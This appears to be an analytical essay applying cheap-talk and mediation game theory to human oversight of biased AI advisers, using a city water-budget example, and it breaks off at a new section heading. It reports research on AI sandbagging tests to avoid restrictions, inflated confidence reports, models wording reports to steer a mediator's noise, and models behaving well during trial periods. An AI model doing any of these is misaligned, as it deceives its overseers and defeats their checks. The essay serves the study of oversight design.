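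A button that lets the engineer request a new summary does the same damage if each request triggers a new lottery. The mediator can avoid this by running the lottery once for each decision and reusing the result, however many messages arrive. To do so, it has to recognise when a reworded report concerns the same decision as the last one.

The noise doesn't help if the engineer can read the original message. An engineer who saw that the sender had reported "low" would spend 0.1, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.2. A sender with θ just below 0.2 wants the engineer to spend nearly 0.4 and prefers 0.6 to 0.1, so it would report "high" instead. The cut would then return to 0.1 and the loss to 0.0608.

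A promise not to look is not enough. If the sender believed it, an engineer who secretly read the report would have a loss of only 0.0433, and the sender can foresee that temptation. Whitmeyer makes the same point with a company executive who has to decide whether to close a branch. The branch is viable with probability 2/3, and its manager knows whether it is viable and wants it kept open. If the executive watches the manager's investment decisions directly, the manager behaves the same way whether or not the branch is viable, and the executive decides correctly two times in three. If a middle manager reports only half of the bad signs to the executive, the branch manager invests according to whether the branch is viable, and the executive is right five times in six. An executive who could see the investment decisions could not credibly promise to ignore them.

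The noise also works only if the engineer cannot tell when it has occurred. Section-by-section redactions that leave a visible gap would fail, because the engineer could treat every unmarked message as genuine. At a bias of 0.2, the sender would return to the cutoff used in direct talk. With one message in sixteen missing, the loss would be 0.0622, slightly more than with no mediator.

Privacy also matters when several informed parties use one mediator. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies rival firms that set prices, each knowing only the demand for its own product. The mediator sometimes reveals that every firm has reported demand below a cut-off. A firm that admits to low demand may therefore learn about its rivals, which can make up for the lower prices they charge in response. If the firms made public announcements instead, each would hear its rivals'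 reports whatever it said itself, so it would lose this reward for honesty. In the paper's pricing example, as long as prices exceed the firms' common cost, public announcements convey nothing, but a mediator can still help if the lowest possible demand is far enough below average.

### Can a language model supply the noise?

A language model's output is already partly random, because the software samples each word from the probabilities that the model assigns. This randomness is a poor substitute for random draws with chosen odds. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions, one of which was a coin flip with a 70% chance of heads. When each draw was a separate request, as it would be for a mediator handling separate decisions, ten of the 11 models failed the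 statistical test on every distribution.

The failures would be easy to exploit. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each equally often. An attacker who targeted the server that the model neglected could succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% if the model had chosen evenly at random. In the researchers' other sampling tests, changing the temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is) did not fix the problem.

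A mediator is also vulnerable because the sender writes most of the text it reads. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that the bias in four models' coin flips changed with the wording used to describe the coin. The experiment didn't test whether surrounding text has the same effect, but if it does, a capable model could word its report so that the mediator rarely adds noise.

The randomness doesn't have to come from the model. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random number they are given into a draw from the required distribution. For the rule above, the trusted model doesn't even need to do that. It can judge whether the report is high or low, and a few lines of ordinary code can run the 1/16 lottery and issue the recommendation.

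The trusted model's ordinary mistakes may already provide the helpful noise. A weaker model will sometimes misread a report, and the engineer often can't tell when. At a bias of 0.2, if these mistakes always turned "high" into "low", any error rate below 2/7, or about 29%, would still beat direct talk. But the best rate depends on the bias. It is 1/126 at a bias of 0.1, 1/16 at 0.2 and about 13% at 0.3. At a bias of 0.1, an error rate of 1/16 would raise the engineer's loss to about 0.034, compared with 0.031 for direct talk. An operator who doesn't know the bias therefore can't be sure that a given error rate is helping.

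The direction of the mistakes also matters. Suppose the summariser instead turns one "low" in ten into "high", and both words keep their ordinary meanings. At a bias of 0.2, the engineer's loss then rises to about 0.064, higher than with no mediator. A summariser that tends to overemphasise alarming passages would make this kind of mistake when the capable model is biased towards more spending.

Ordinary mistakes also depend on how the sender writes. A capable model can make its recommendation harder for the summariser to miss by repeating it on every page of a sixty-page report, which is like resending it within a single message. Blume and colleagues show that noise can still help when some messages are more error-prone than others. If the error rates vary continuously and include the ideal one, there are equilibria with losses arbitrarily close to the best possible. In these equilibria,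 however, high senders use a few particular messages with the right error rate, and the receiver takes every other message to mean "low". The engineer would have to read a clearer and more emphatic request for money as a sign that little is needed. People reading ordinary English almost certainly won't settle on such a code, though players in an abstract game can.

Deliberate noise is worth adding only if the capable model responds to it. It doesn't help if the model simply adds its bias to the true value, as the models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues mostly did. An engineer who subtracts that bias has zero loss, and erasing one message in sixteen would raise the loss to about 0.005. An operator can test the capable model beforehand by asking it for advice on cases with known answers, with and without telling it about the noise, and checking whether its reports are more informative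 when it has been told.

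## When does a neutral mediator add nothing?

A neutral mediator that knows only what the sender tells it adds nothing when the person's only choice is to approve or reject. In the water department example, it also adds nothing if the bias is at most 1/8 and the engineer and the capable model can talk for two rounds, or if the bias is above 1/2. In theory, a mediator helps when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2. But when researchers gave pairs of people the theoretically best mediator for a dispute, the pairs settled no more often than by talking directly.

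### Yes-or-no decisions

Many AI agents ask for permission before doing something hard to undo, such as deleting files or making a payment. Suppose the capable model asks the engineer to approve a repair contract, and the engineer can only approve or reject it. The mediator receives the model's report privately and recommends approval or rejection, and it may randomize its recommendation.

Any such rule gives each report some probability of approval. A model that wants approval picks the report with the highest probability, and a model that wants rejection picks the one with the lowest, so the mediator can learn only which outcome the model wants. Noise helped in the budget example because lotteries over amounts of money differ in both average and spread, so senders with different values of θ choose different ones. With two options, lotteries differ only in the probability of approval, so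 every model that wants approval ranks them in the same order.

What the engineer can do with this information depends on whether approval is good or bad, on average, in each group of contracts.

- If approval is good when the model wants it and bad when the model doesn't, the engineer can simply do what the model asks.
- If approval is good in both groups, the engineer approves everything and would overrule any recommendation to reject. If it is bad in both, the engineer rejects everything.
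- If approval is bad when the model wants it and good when it doesn't, the engineer would like to do the opposite of what the model asks, but the model would then reverse its requests. A mediator's recommendation can only lean towards what the model wants, which is the wrong way, so the engineer ignores it.

A mediator can't raise the best payoff that either side could get without one, because a single direct message does equally well each time. This assumes that the engineer has no private information and that the request only informs the decision.

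An agent that wants approval for everything it proposes is the hardest case for an approval prompt. As with the sales assistant mentioned earlier, its requests don't help anyone tell good proposals from bad ones, and randomly withholding some requests doesn't change that. Evidence that someone can check would help.

A mediator can still change the outcome for a third party. Suppose two thirds of contracts are sound, the model wants only those approved, and the engineer gains as much from approving a sound contract as from rejecting an unsound one. If the model and engineer talk directly, the engineer approves every sound contract. A mediator could instead recommend approval for only half of the sound contracts and rejection for all the others. Half of the contracts it recommended rejecting would then be sound, so the engineer would have no reason to overrule it. Approvals would fall from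 two thirds of all contracts to one third, and no direct conversation with a fixed number of rounds could reduce them that far.

When a mediator holds back a sound request, the engineer and the model both lose, but residents who don't want their street dug up gain. An operator could gain too, if it is liable for the damage that approved actions cause but loses nothing when a good one is turned down. It would then have a reason to prefer a mediator that holds back sound requests.

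### A third option

The result requires exactly two options. Suppose that the engineer can also approve a small trial and that sound and unsound contracts are equally likely. The payoffs in this invented example are as follows.

| Engineer's choice | Engineer's payoff if sound | Engineer's payoff if unsound | Model's payoff if sound | Model's payoff if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve in full | 10 | −20 | 2 | 1 |
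| Approve a trial | 6 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model with an unsound contract prefers a trial to full approval, perhaps because a small failure attracts less attention, and prefers full approval to rejection. If the engineer believed whatever the model said, the model would claim that the contract was sound, because admitting otherwise would lead to rejection. No direct conversation of fixed length solves this problem, so the engineer orders a trial every time and gets an average payoff of 2.

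A mediator could recommend full approval for half of the contracts that the model reports as sound, and a trial for all the others. A model with an unsound contract then gets 2 by admitting it and an average of 1.5 by claiming it is sound, so it tells the truth. When the mediator recommends a trial, the contract has a one-third chance of being sound, and a trial is still the engineer's best choice. The engineer's average payoff rises to 3, and the model's average payoff also rises.

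The trial button adds more than the mediator here. With only "approve" and "reject", the engineer would reject everything and get 0. Adding the trial button raises that to 2, and then adding the mediator raises it to 3. An operator considering putting a trusted model in front of a yes-or-no prompt might therefore first check whether the prompt could offer an option between the two.

Real approval prompts also tend to come in series. An agent that asks for permission twenty times during one task can receive more than a million combinations of yes-or-no answers. If the agent's objective depends on the combination, the two-option result no longer applies to the task as a whole.

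### Talking for longer

In the budget example the engineer can spend any amount, so a mediator has room to help. But so does a longer conversation. Goltsman and colleagues show that at any bias up to 1/8, a two-round conversation designed by the economists Krishna and Morgan does exactly as well as the best mediator. At a bias of 0.1, it could go like this:

1. The model says whether θ is below or above 0.2.
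2. At the same moment, the model and the engineer each reveal a whole number from 0 to 8, chosen at random. They add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 9.
3. If the model said "below", the engineer spends 0.1, whatever the remainder.
4. If the model said "above" and the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the conversation ends and the engineer spends 0.6.
5. If the model said "above" and the remainder is 4 or more, the model also says whether θ is below or above 0.4. The engineer then spends 0.3 or 0.7.

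The exchange of numbers is a jointly controlled lottery. If the engineer picks each number with equal probability, every remainder is equally likely whatever the model picks, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Neither side can bias the result alone, so they don't need anyone else to run the lottery.

The lottery makes exaggeration risky. When θ is 0.2, the best outcome for the model is for the city to spend 0.3. If the model says "below", the city spends 0.1, a loss of 0.04. If it says "above", the city spends 0.3 with probability 5/9, but with probability 4/9 the conversation stops and the city spends 0.6. The average loss is 4/9 × 0.09, which is also 0.04. When θ is lower, the model would lose more if the city spent 0.6, so it says "below". Without that risk, it would say "above" in those cases too, and the three-way division of the range would fail, as it does when the model sends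 a single message.

The engineer's loss is 0.0300, which equals the best mediator's loss of b(1 − b)/3. As with the mediators in the previous section, this is because the model is certain to get its favourite action, 0.1, when θ is 0.

The improvement is small, however, since a single direct message already achieves 0.0308. At biases up to 1/8, the best mediator reduces the loss from a single message by at most a twelfth, and at some of these biases, including 1/8 and 1/18, it doesn't reduce the loss at all. At a bias of 1/4, by comparison, it reduces the loss by a quarter. Operators who believe a model's aims are close to the user's therefore have little to gain from a neutral mediator, even if a second round of talk is impractical.

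A second round may well be impractical. In an ordinary chat, the two sides write in turn, so a model that saw the engineer's number first could pick its own number to produce the remainder it wanted. A few lines of code that hold each number until both have arrived would prevent this.

Stopping is harder, because once the model has said "above", a second question would cut the engineer's expected loss from 0.053 to 0.023, so the engineer has every reason to ask it. In the equilibrium, the engineer ignores whatever the model says after the lottery ends the conversation, so the model has no reason to say anything useful. But if the model expects the engineer to keep asking and listening, the risk of an outcome of 0.6 no longer deters it, and it exaggerates from the start. Software that closed the conversation on time would solve the problem, but it would be doing part of a mediator's job.

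### Where conversation falls short

When the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds matches the best mediator. A bias of 0.2 is a clear example.

The conversation can match the mediator only if it ends with the engineer spending exactly 0.2 when θ is 0. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the states leading to 0.2 in such a conversation would form an unbroken range starting at 0. The engineer will spend 0.2 only if it is the average of that range, so the range must run from 0 to 0.4.

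A model that knows θ is just under 0.4 wants the engineer to spend almost 0.6. If it is honest, the engineer spends 0.2. If it pretends that θ is above 0.4, it can guarantee spending between 0.4 and 0.7 (the average of all the higher states). Any amount in that range is closer to the model's target than 0.2, so the model exaggerates and the arrangement fails. In general, honesty at the top of the low range misses the model's target by 2b, while exaggeration can miss it by as much as 1/2 − 2b. The possible miss from exaggerating is large enough to deter the model only when b is at most 1/8.

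The mediator avoids this because it also recommends 0.2 for a few high reports, so the range of honest low reports can stop at 0.2. An engineer who talks to the model directly knows which reports are high and can't be made to mistake them for low ones.

Goltsman and colleagues left partly open how close conversation can come to the mediator in this range. Another of Krishna and Morgan's equilibria conveys some information up to a bias of about 0.35, but Goltsman and colleagues did not know whether it was the best available, and they knew of no informative conversation at higher biases. They also could not rule out that a conversation with no fixed limit on its length would match the mediator. When the bias is above 1/2, mediation fails too, and the engineer does best to spend 0.5 whatever anyone says.

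### Controlling what the sender knows

All of this assumes the capable model already knows θ. An operator who decides which records the model may open, and in what order, can sometimes do much better than any mediator. In *Dynamic learning and strategic communication*, Ivanov studies a decision-maker who chooses an experiment in each round. Only the expert sees the result, and then sends a cheap-talk message about it. Ivanov shows that the decision-maker can obtain perfect information this way, even though their preferences conflict.

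An example with a single test shows part of the reason. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the model can learn only whether θ is above or below 0.5. If the answer is "below", the model's best guess for θ is 0.25, and its target for the city's spending is 0.45. The engineer spends 0.25 after an honest report and 0.75 after a false one. The model tells the truth because 0.25 is closer to its target. Knowing less leaves it with only a large lie to tell, which would push spending too far past the target. The engineer's loss is about 0.021, compared with 0.053 under the best mediator for a model that knows θ exactly.

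The method fails if the model can work out θ from its training or from other files. A capable model may often be able to, and the operator may not notice.

### Rivals with private costs

A mediator can also add nothing when several parties have private information. In an earlier example, rival firms each knew the demand for their own product, and a mediator could sometimes help. Dai and Merotto prove that a mediator can't help if the firms' private information is instead about their costs, however those costs are distributed.

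A high-cost firm wants to charge a high price, but it gains less than a low-cost firm when rivals raise theirs, because it earns less on each extra sale. Low-cost firms are therefore the most tempted to give whatever report pushes rivals' prices up. To keep them honest, the mediator would have to reward a report of low costs with higher prices from rivals. But rivals who suspect that a competitor has low costs expect it to charge less, so they lower their own prices. A mediator between competing firms' purchasing or pricing agents could face the same problem.

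### A mediator in the laboratory

Theorists compare the best equilibrium with a mediator to the best one without, but people may reach neither. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested Hörner and colleagues' model of conflict, in which the mediator's advantage comes from hearing each side in confidence.

Two participants had to divide 100 points. Each was privately either strong or weak. If they failed to agree, the total shrank to 70. A strong participant facing a weak one then got all 70, while two of equal strength got 35 each. Before the division, each could claim to be strong, admit to being weak or stay silent. In one version, they sent these messages to each other and then made demands. In another, they sent them to a computer running the optimal mediation program, which either proposed a division or refused to mediate. A screen in the room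 displayed the program throughout. In a third version, another participant acted as mediator, with no announced rule.

The experiment had 12 sessions with 12 people in each, most of them undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Every group played all three versions. The chance of being strong was 1/2 in half of the sessions and 1/3 in the other half.

| Result | Chance of being strong | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best equilibrium with the computer |
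|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak participants who admitted weakness | 1/2 | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak participants who admitted weakness | 1/3 | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that settled peacefully | 1/2 | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Pairs that settled peacefully | 1/3 | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

About twice as many weak participants told the truth to the computer mediator as to their opponents, so confidentiality worked as intended. But pairs with the computer mediator settled no more often than pairs who talked directly, and pairs with a human mediator settled somewhat less often.

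The optimal program leaves no margin for error. When the chance of being strong is 1/2, the program sometimes proposes an equal split to a strong participant and a weak one, and sometimes to two strong ones. If everyone is honest, a strong participant who receives this offer faces another strong one with probability 4/7 and a weak one with probability 3/7. Fighting then yields an average of 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as accepting.

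Suppose that one weak participant in ten claims to be strong. The opponent behind an equal split is then slightly more likely to be weak, so fighting yields about 50.3. That extra third of a point makes rejection the better choice for every strong participant. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has the same effect. In the experiment, strong participants who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

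The program for the other sessions never hides a truthful strong participant's opponent in this way, but peace was no more common there. Many strong participants claimed to be weak or stayed silent, then rejected the offers that followed. They lost nothing by doing this, because a strong participant gets 70 from a weak one either by agreement or by fighting. Their weak opponents got nothing when they could have had 30.

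Over 90% of participants in the strong role, and 64% in the weak role, lost less than 5% of their potential earnings through mistakes, measured against the best response to the others' behaviour. Casella and colleagues suggest that a program that made honesty and acceptance strictly better than the alternatives might do better in practice, even if it did somewhat worse in theory.

The three-option example above has such slack. The mediator could recommend full approval for two thirds of the reportedly sound contracts instead of half, raising the engineer's average payoff from 3 to 3.33. But an engineer advised to order a trial would then be indifferent between ordering it and rejecting the contract, so the slightest extra doubt would make the engineer reject every contract recommended for trial. The budget rule is less brittle because an engineer who slightly doubts a recommendation of 0.2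 changes the spending only slightly.

### Wording, habit and language models

Other experiments support mediation more strongly, including the two-state test described earlier. In that test, Blume and colleagues also found that people who talked directly revealed more in the first rounds than theory predicts, which narrows a mediator's advantage. Someone who consults a capable model only occasionally may never get past the equivalent of those first rounds.

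The published version of that experiment adds that mediation improved information sharing only when the language participants could use fitted the way the mediator handled messages. Blume and colleagues found that mediation worked with several languages that fitted and failed with one that didn't. These results sharply contradicted a prediction shared by several standard ways of choosing among equilibria, but matched a theory in which people start from the ordinary meaning of words and reason a few steps from there. This is a reason for a model that mediates in plain English to avoid rules that give words unusual meanings.

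Blume and colleagues' survey of related work describes an experiment by Chassang and Zehnder on whistleblowing, in which a mediator also improved the flow of information. It also describes their own test of randomised response, a survey method in which a private die roll decides which question a person answers, so that a "yes" proves little. Participants answered more truthfully with the die, though many still lied. In both experiments the danger to the speaker came from being identified, which is easier to grasp than the danger of being believed too precisely about a pipeline.

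Laboratory participants usually choose from a handful of messages, whereas a language model can write anything. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, say it is unclear whether such limited sets are enough. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the sender's role, the models revealed far more than equilibrium allows, as people do at first. A neutral mediator has little to add when senders reveal this much.

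A test of mediation with language models should measure the quality of the final decision as well as the honesty of the messages. In the conflict experiment, honesty among weak participants nearly doubled but the rate of agreement did not change, so measuring only the messages' honesty would have made the mediator look successful.

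## Does mediation weaken the case for letting the AI decide?

Mediation weakens the case for letting the AI decide, but only slightly. In the water department example, an engineer who can only get a single message of advice from the capable model does better by handing it the decision whenever its bias is below about 0.289. With the best possible mediator, that limit falls to 0.25. If the engineer hands over the decision but caps the spending, she does better than she would with any mediator at every bias below 1/2. These results assume that the engineer knows the bias, that the cap holds, and that no mistake is disastrous, and all three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

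### The case for handing over the decision

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared asking a biased expert for advice with letting the expert decide. The decision-maker does better to let the expert decide as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

In the budget example, letting the model decide without restriction (full delegation) means that the city spends θ + b. Spending is off by b whatever the state, so the engineer's loss is b². If the model instead sends one message that distinguishes N intervals, the loss is

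1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

An informative message needs at least two intervals, so N² − 1 is at least 3 and the second term alone is at least b², the engineer's loss under full delegation. Full delegation therefore beats any single informative message. If the message is uninformative, the engineer's loss is 1/12, and full delegation is still better when b² is below 1/12, which corresponds to a bias below about 0.289.

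The vagueness of the model's advice hurts the engineer more than the bias itself would. Letting the model decide also reduces its own loss to zero.

The argument applies only if the model's advice is strategic. If the model reports the true value plus a known bias, as most models did in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the engineer can subtract the bias and already has a loss of zero. Letting the model decide would raise the loss to b².

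The argument also requires a decision with more than two options. By the reasoning in the previous section, it never helps an engineer who can only approve or reject a contract.

### Adding a cap

The engineer can let the model choose any amount up to a limit, an arrangement called capped delegation. The best limit is 1 − b, which is 0.8 when the bias b is 0.2. The model then spends θ + 0.2 when θ is below 0.6, and 0.8 when θ is higher.

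In general, the cap has no effect over a range of length 1 − 2b, where spending is b too high. Over the remaining range, of length 2b, the error goes from b too high to b too low, which contributes 2b³/3. The loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

Goltsman and colleagues proved that no binding rule can do better. Adding lotteries doesn't help, even though the best mediator needs them. Suppose a binding rule brought average spending a little closer to θ in the lowest states. To keep the model from exaggerating, the rule would have to make the outcome riskier in every higher state. At any bias up to 1/2, the added risk hurts the engineer more than the better-targeted spending helps.

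The table compares the engineer's losses under the four arrangements.

| Bias | One direct message | Best mediator | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0657 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

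The best mediator's loss is b(1 − b)/3, as derived earlier, and it equals b² when b is 1/4. Mediation therefore changes the ranking only between 0.25 and 0.289, where full delegation beats a direct message but loses to the mediator. Subtracting the capped loss from the mediator's loss gives

b(1 − 2b)²/3

This is positive at every bias below 1/2. At 1/2 the two losses are equal, and the engineer does just as well by spending 0.5 without consulting anyone.

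The model also does better under the cap. At a bias of 0.2, its loss is 0.021, compared with 0.093 under the best mediator.

The cap has this advantage because the engineer gives up the right to overrule the model. If the model spends 0.5, the engineer can work out that θ is 0.3 and would rather spend 0.3. But if the engineer then overruled the model, its choices would become advice again, and it would start to exaggerate. Dessein found that even keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. Requiring a person to sign off on each of an agent's actions may therefore have a hidden drawback, although the theory leaves out accidents that this might prevent.

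Restricting what the model knows can work even better. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, communication beats delegation, reversing Dessein's ranking, when the decision-maker can limit how precise the expert's information is. In the previous section's single-test example, with a bias of 0.2, the engineer's loss was 0.021, lower than under the best cap.

### When the AI knows more

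As AI systems become more capable, they will probably know more that the people they advise do not. The formal model can represent this with a wider range of possible states. Suppose the capable model always wants to spend $0.2 million more than is right, and the engineer knows only that the right sum lies somewhere in a range $1 million, $2 million or $4 million wide. The range is wider because the capable model has learned about things that neither of them knew before, not because the engineer has forgotten anything. When neither knew about these things, they added the same amount to the loss under every arrangement.

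What matters for the ranking is the bias divided by the width of the range. The losses below are in squared millions of dollars.

| Width of range | Relative bias | One direct message | Best mediator | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| $2 million | 0.10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| $4 million | 0.05 | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.040 | 0.037 |

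The loss from full delegation stays the same because the model uses all its information and still overspends by $0.2 million. With or without a mediator, the loss from advice grows because the model can convey only a small part of the additional information.

The mediator's contribution also shrinks. The mediator closes 36% of the gap between a direct message and full delegation at a relative bias of 0.2, but only 4% at 0.1 and less than 1% at 0.05. The decline isn't steady, since the share is zero at a relative bias of 1/8 and 11% at 1/12. But for any relative bias b below 1/4, the share is at most b/(1 − 3b), so it approaches zero as the knowledge gap widens.

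If this is right, a mediator that only handles messages is least useful with the most capable systems, which are also the ones people are most tempted to let decide. The cap also helps less as the range widens. At a width of $4 million, it binds only when the right sum is in the top tenth of the range, and it reduces the loss from full delegation by 7%.

### If the bias grows or is unknown

The bias may not stay at $0.2 million. If it grows in proportion to the range, the relative bias doesn't change and neither does the ranking. If it grows faster, full delegation can become the worst choice. Suppose the range widens from $1 million to $4 million while the bias rises from $0.2 million to $1.2 million. The relative bias is then 0.3, and full delegation is worse than no advice. A cap set for the new bias would still beat the best mediator, but the operator would have to know that the bias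 had changed.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same quadratic losses to an AI whose capability and bias are both unknown. In its model, capability limits how large an action the AI can take, and each AI's bias depends on its capability. A less capable AI cannot fake success on a test, but a more capable one can pass for less capable by failing on purpose (sandbagging), so tests might not reveal an AI's capability or its bias.

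If more capable AIs are less biased, the operator can give them looser caps and do as well as if it knew every AI's bias. No AI gains by failing a test, because that would only tighten its cap. If more capable AIs are more biased, the operator would like to give them tighter caps, but then a capable AI could get a looser one by failing tests on purpose. The operator therefore does best by setting the same cap for all of them, and the tests add nothing. Bergemann and colleagues point to experiments in which frontier models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

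Uncertainty about the AI's bias need not add much to the loss, as long as the operator knows how likely each bias is. When every AI can take any action, the best single cap is one minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided no possible bias exceeds the cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the cap is about 0.78 and the average loss is 0.033. Knowing the bias in each case would reduce the average loss only to 0.031. The best mediator's losses at those two biases average 0.05.

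Real operators don't know exactly how far an AI's values differ from their own. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, criticise classic delegation models, including Dessein's, for assuming that this bias is known. Their framework treats an AI's values, its accuracy and the range of problems it can reach as uncertain. They prove that someone willing to let an AI decide every kind of problem must believe its values match their own almost perfectly. Delegating one kind of problem can be sensible even if the AI is considerably misaligned, because its better information may outweigh the misalignment. A city could therefore reasonably let a model set repair budgets without letting it decide which contracts to cancel or whom to hire.

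### Who sets the cap

A spending limit is easy to enforce if the city's payment software rejects anything above it. Many of the things an AI agent does can't be measured the way spending can, so an operator can't easily cap how misleading a negotiation is or how much risk a code change creates. The operator also has to know the direction of the bias, since a model that tends to spend too little needs a minimum instead of a maximum.

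A limit that changes what the AI does also has a drawback. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies agents that act on the preferences a user reports to them. It proves that if a user has a single best action, and a guardrail blocks that action when the user reports honestly but allows it under some other report, the user has a reason to misreport. The cap in the budget example avoids this problem by making some actions unavailable to everyone, so even a pipeline that needs the whole budget gets at most 80% of it.

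An organisation may control only part of what its AI system does. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organisation delegating to an AI whose limits the vendor has already set. Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama, from before and after alignment training (the vendor's training towards values such as safety and honesty). Across 20 business scenarios with two options each, this training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. GPT and Claude were at least as rigid. A water department can set its own payment limit, but it can't retrain the model to remove the model's bias, and a vendor update could change that bias.

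The trusted weaker model could help by setting the cap instead of rewriting the advice. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a weak monitor that doesn't know θ but can observe the stronger model's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. If the monitor is unbiased and can choose which actions to permit, it sets the cap at 1 − b, and the person's loss is again b² − 4b³/3, or 0.054 at a bias of 0.3. At that bias, a monitor that could only choose between letting the model act freely and imposing a fixed action of 0.5 would impose the fixed action, and the loss would be 0.083.

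In theory, an unbiased monitor that controlled the stronger model's rewards could remove the loss by penalising extra spending just enough to cancel the bias. This would work only if the stronger model responded to those rewards exactly as the theory assumes.

A biased monitor sets the wrong cap. If the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the stronger model's is 0.3, the monitor sets the cap at 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the person's loss rises from 0.054 to 0.063. If the stronger model has no bias, the same monitor forces it to spend at least 0.2, which creates a small loss that would not otherwise exist.

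Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* analyses a similar problem in government, where a minister can reach a well-informed junior official only through a senior one. If the senior's bias lies between the minister's and the junior's, the minister can get the best possible outcome by capping what the senior may authorise. An operator could likewise limit the permissions that the trusted model can grant. The cap doesn't work if the senior is more biased than the junior or biased in the opposite direction. Liang shows that in some of these cases Dessein's result reverses, and the minister does better to keep the decision and hear the junior's advice through the senior.

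### Deciding when to delegate

In the budget example, the engineer chooses once, in advance, whether to hand over the decision. In practice, people often choose task by task, and may rely on the AI's own account of how likely it is to succeed. Relying on that account brings back the problem of biased advice that delegation was meant to avoid.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can either do a task themselves or pay an AI a smaller fee to attempt it. The AI collects the fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user learns how well it performs only by delegating. They prove that honest confidence reports are not an equilibrium in the two-period version of this game. They then put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably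 fail.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that this behaviour would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. A more sophisticated user could recover less than a third of that loss, because the rest comes from information now missing from the reports. If every AI reported strategically, the user should delegate only when more than 64% of them were of the more able type.

People may also misjudge the bias. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models users who overestimate how closely an AI's choices resemble an average person's, or their own. Both errors make users more likely to delegate. In the budget example, an engineer who thought the bias was 0.2 when it was 0.4 would hand over the decision and have a loss of 0.16, nearly twice the loss from having no advice. A cap reduces the loss even when the engineer sets it for the wrong bias. With a cap of 0.8, the loss would be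 0.088.

There is little direct evidence on how well people delegate to AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which involved structured delegation of decisions.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Squaring the error penalizes large mistakes heavily, but the loss is still capped. On the original scale, it reaches its maximum of 1 when the whole budget goes to a pipeline that needs nothing, or when nothing goes to one that needs the whole budget. A model with access to the city's accounts or control systems could do far more damage than that.

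A heavier penalty for large errors would not by itself favour mediation. At a bias of 0.2, both forms of delegation always come within 0.2 of the right share, while the optimal mediator misses it by more than 0.4 in 2.5% of cases, when noise turns a high report into a low recommendation. The case against delegation must depend on the possibility that the model would sometimes choose something much worse than a slightly larger repair budget.

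Even a small added risk of disaster can make mediation the better choice. At a bias of 0.2, capped delegation beats the best mediator by 0.024. If a disaster would cause a loss of 10, and the engineer would prevent it by keeping the decision, mediation is better when handing over control adds more than about a 1 in 400 chance of disaster. With the $4 million range and a bias of $0.2 million, capped delegation's advantage rises to 0.216 and the break-even risk to about 1 in 46. But a system that knows that much more could probably also do more harm, which would lower the break-even risk. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities with much confidence, and a spending cap doesn't prevent disasters unrelated to spending.

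Starting with small decisions may help. *Transferable control* studies cases where one party can hand over control somewhat irreversibly, and notes that putting someone in charge is a way to learn about their ability or loyalty. A city could let the model manage one minor pipeline for a year before trusting it with more. However, a model with longer-term aims would have reason to behave well during the trial, and the city might find it hard to take control back once its own engineers had stopped practising. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that delegation that suits each user can add up to a similar lock-in across a whole society, eroding shared standards for checking what is true.

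## What changes when the mediator can check what it is told?

A mediator that can check the sender's reports against the facts can help the person far more than one that only passes them on, shortens them or adds noise. In the water department example with a bias of 0.2, the best mediator that can't check leaves the engineer with a loss of 0.0533, while one that could look up the right share would reduce the loss to zero. A weaker model can rarely look up the right answer, but even partial checks help a lot. In experiments, language models check well when trusted code shows them exactly what they are approving, but they are much worse at noticing what a stronger model has left out.

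### A seller, a platform and three buyers

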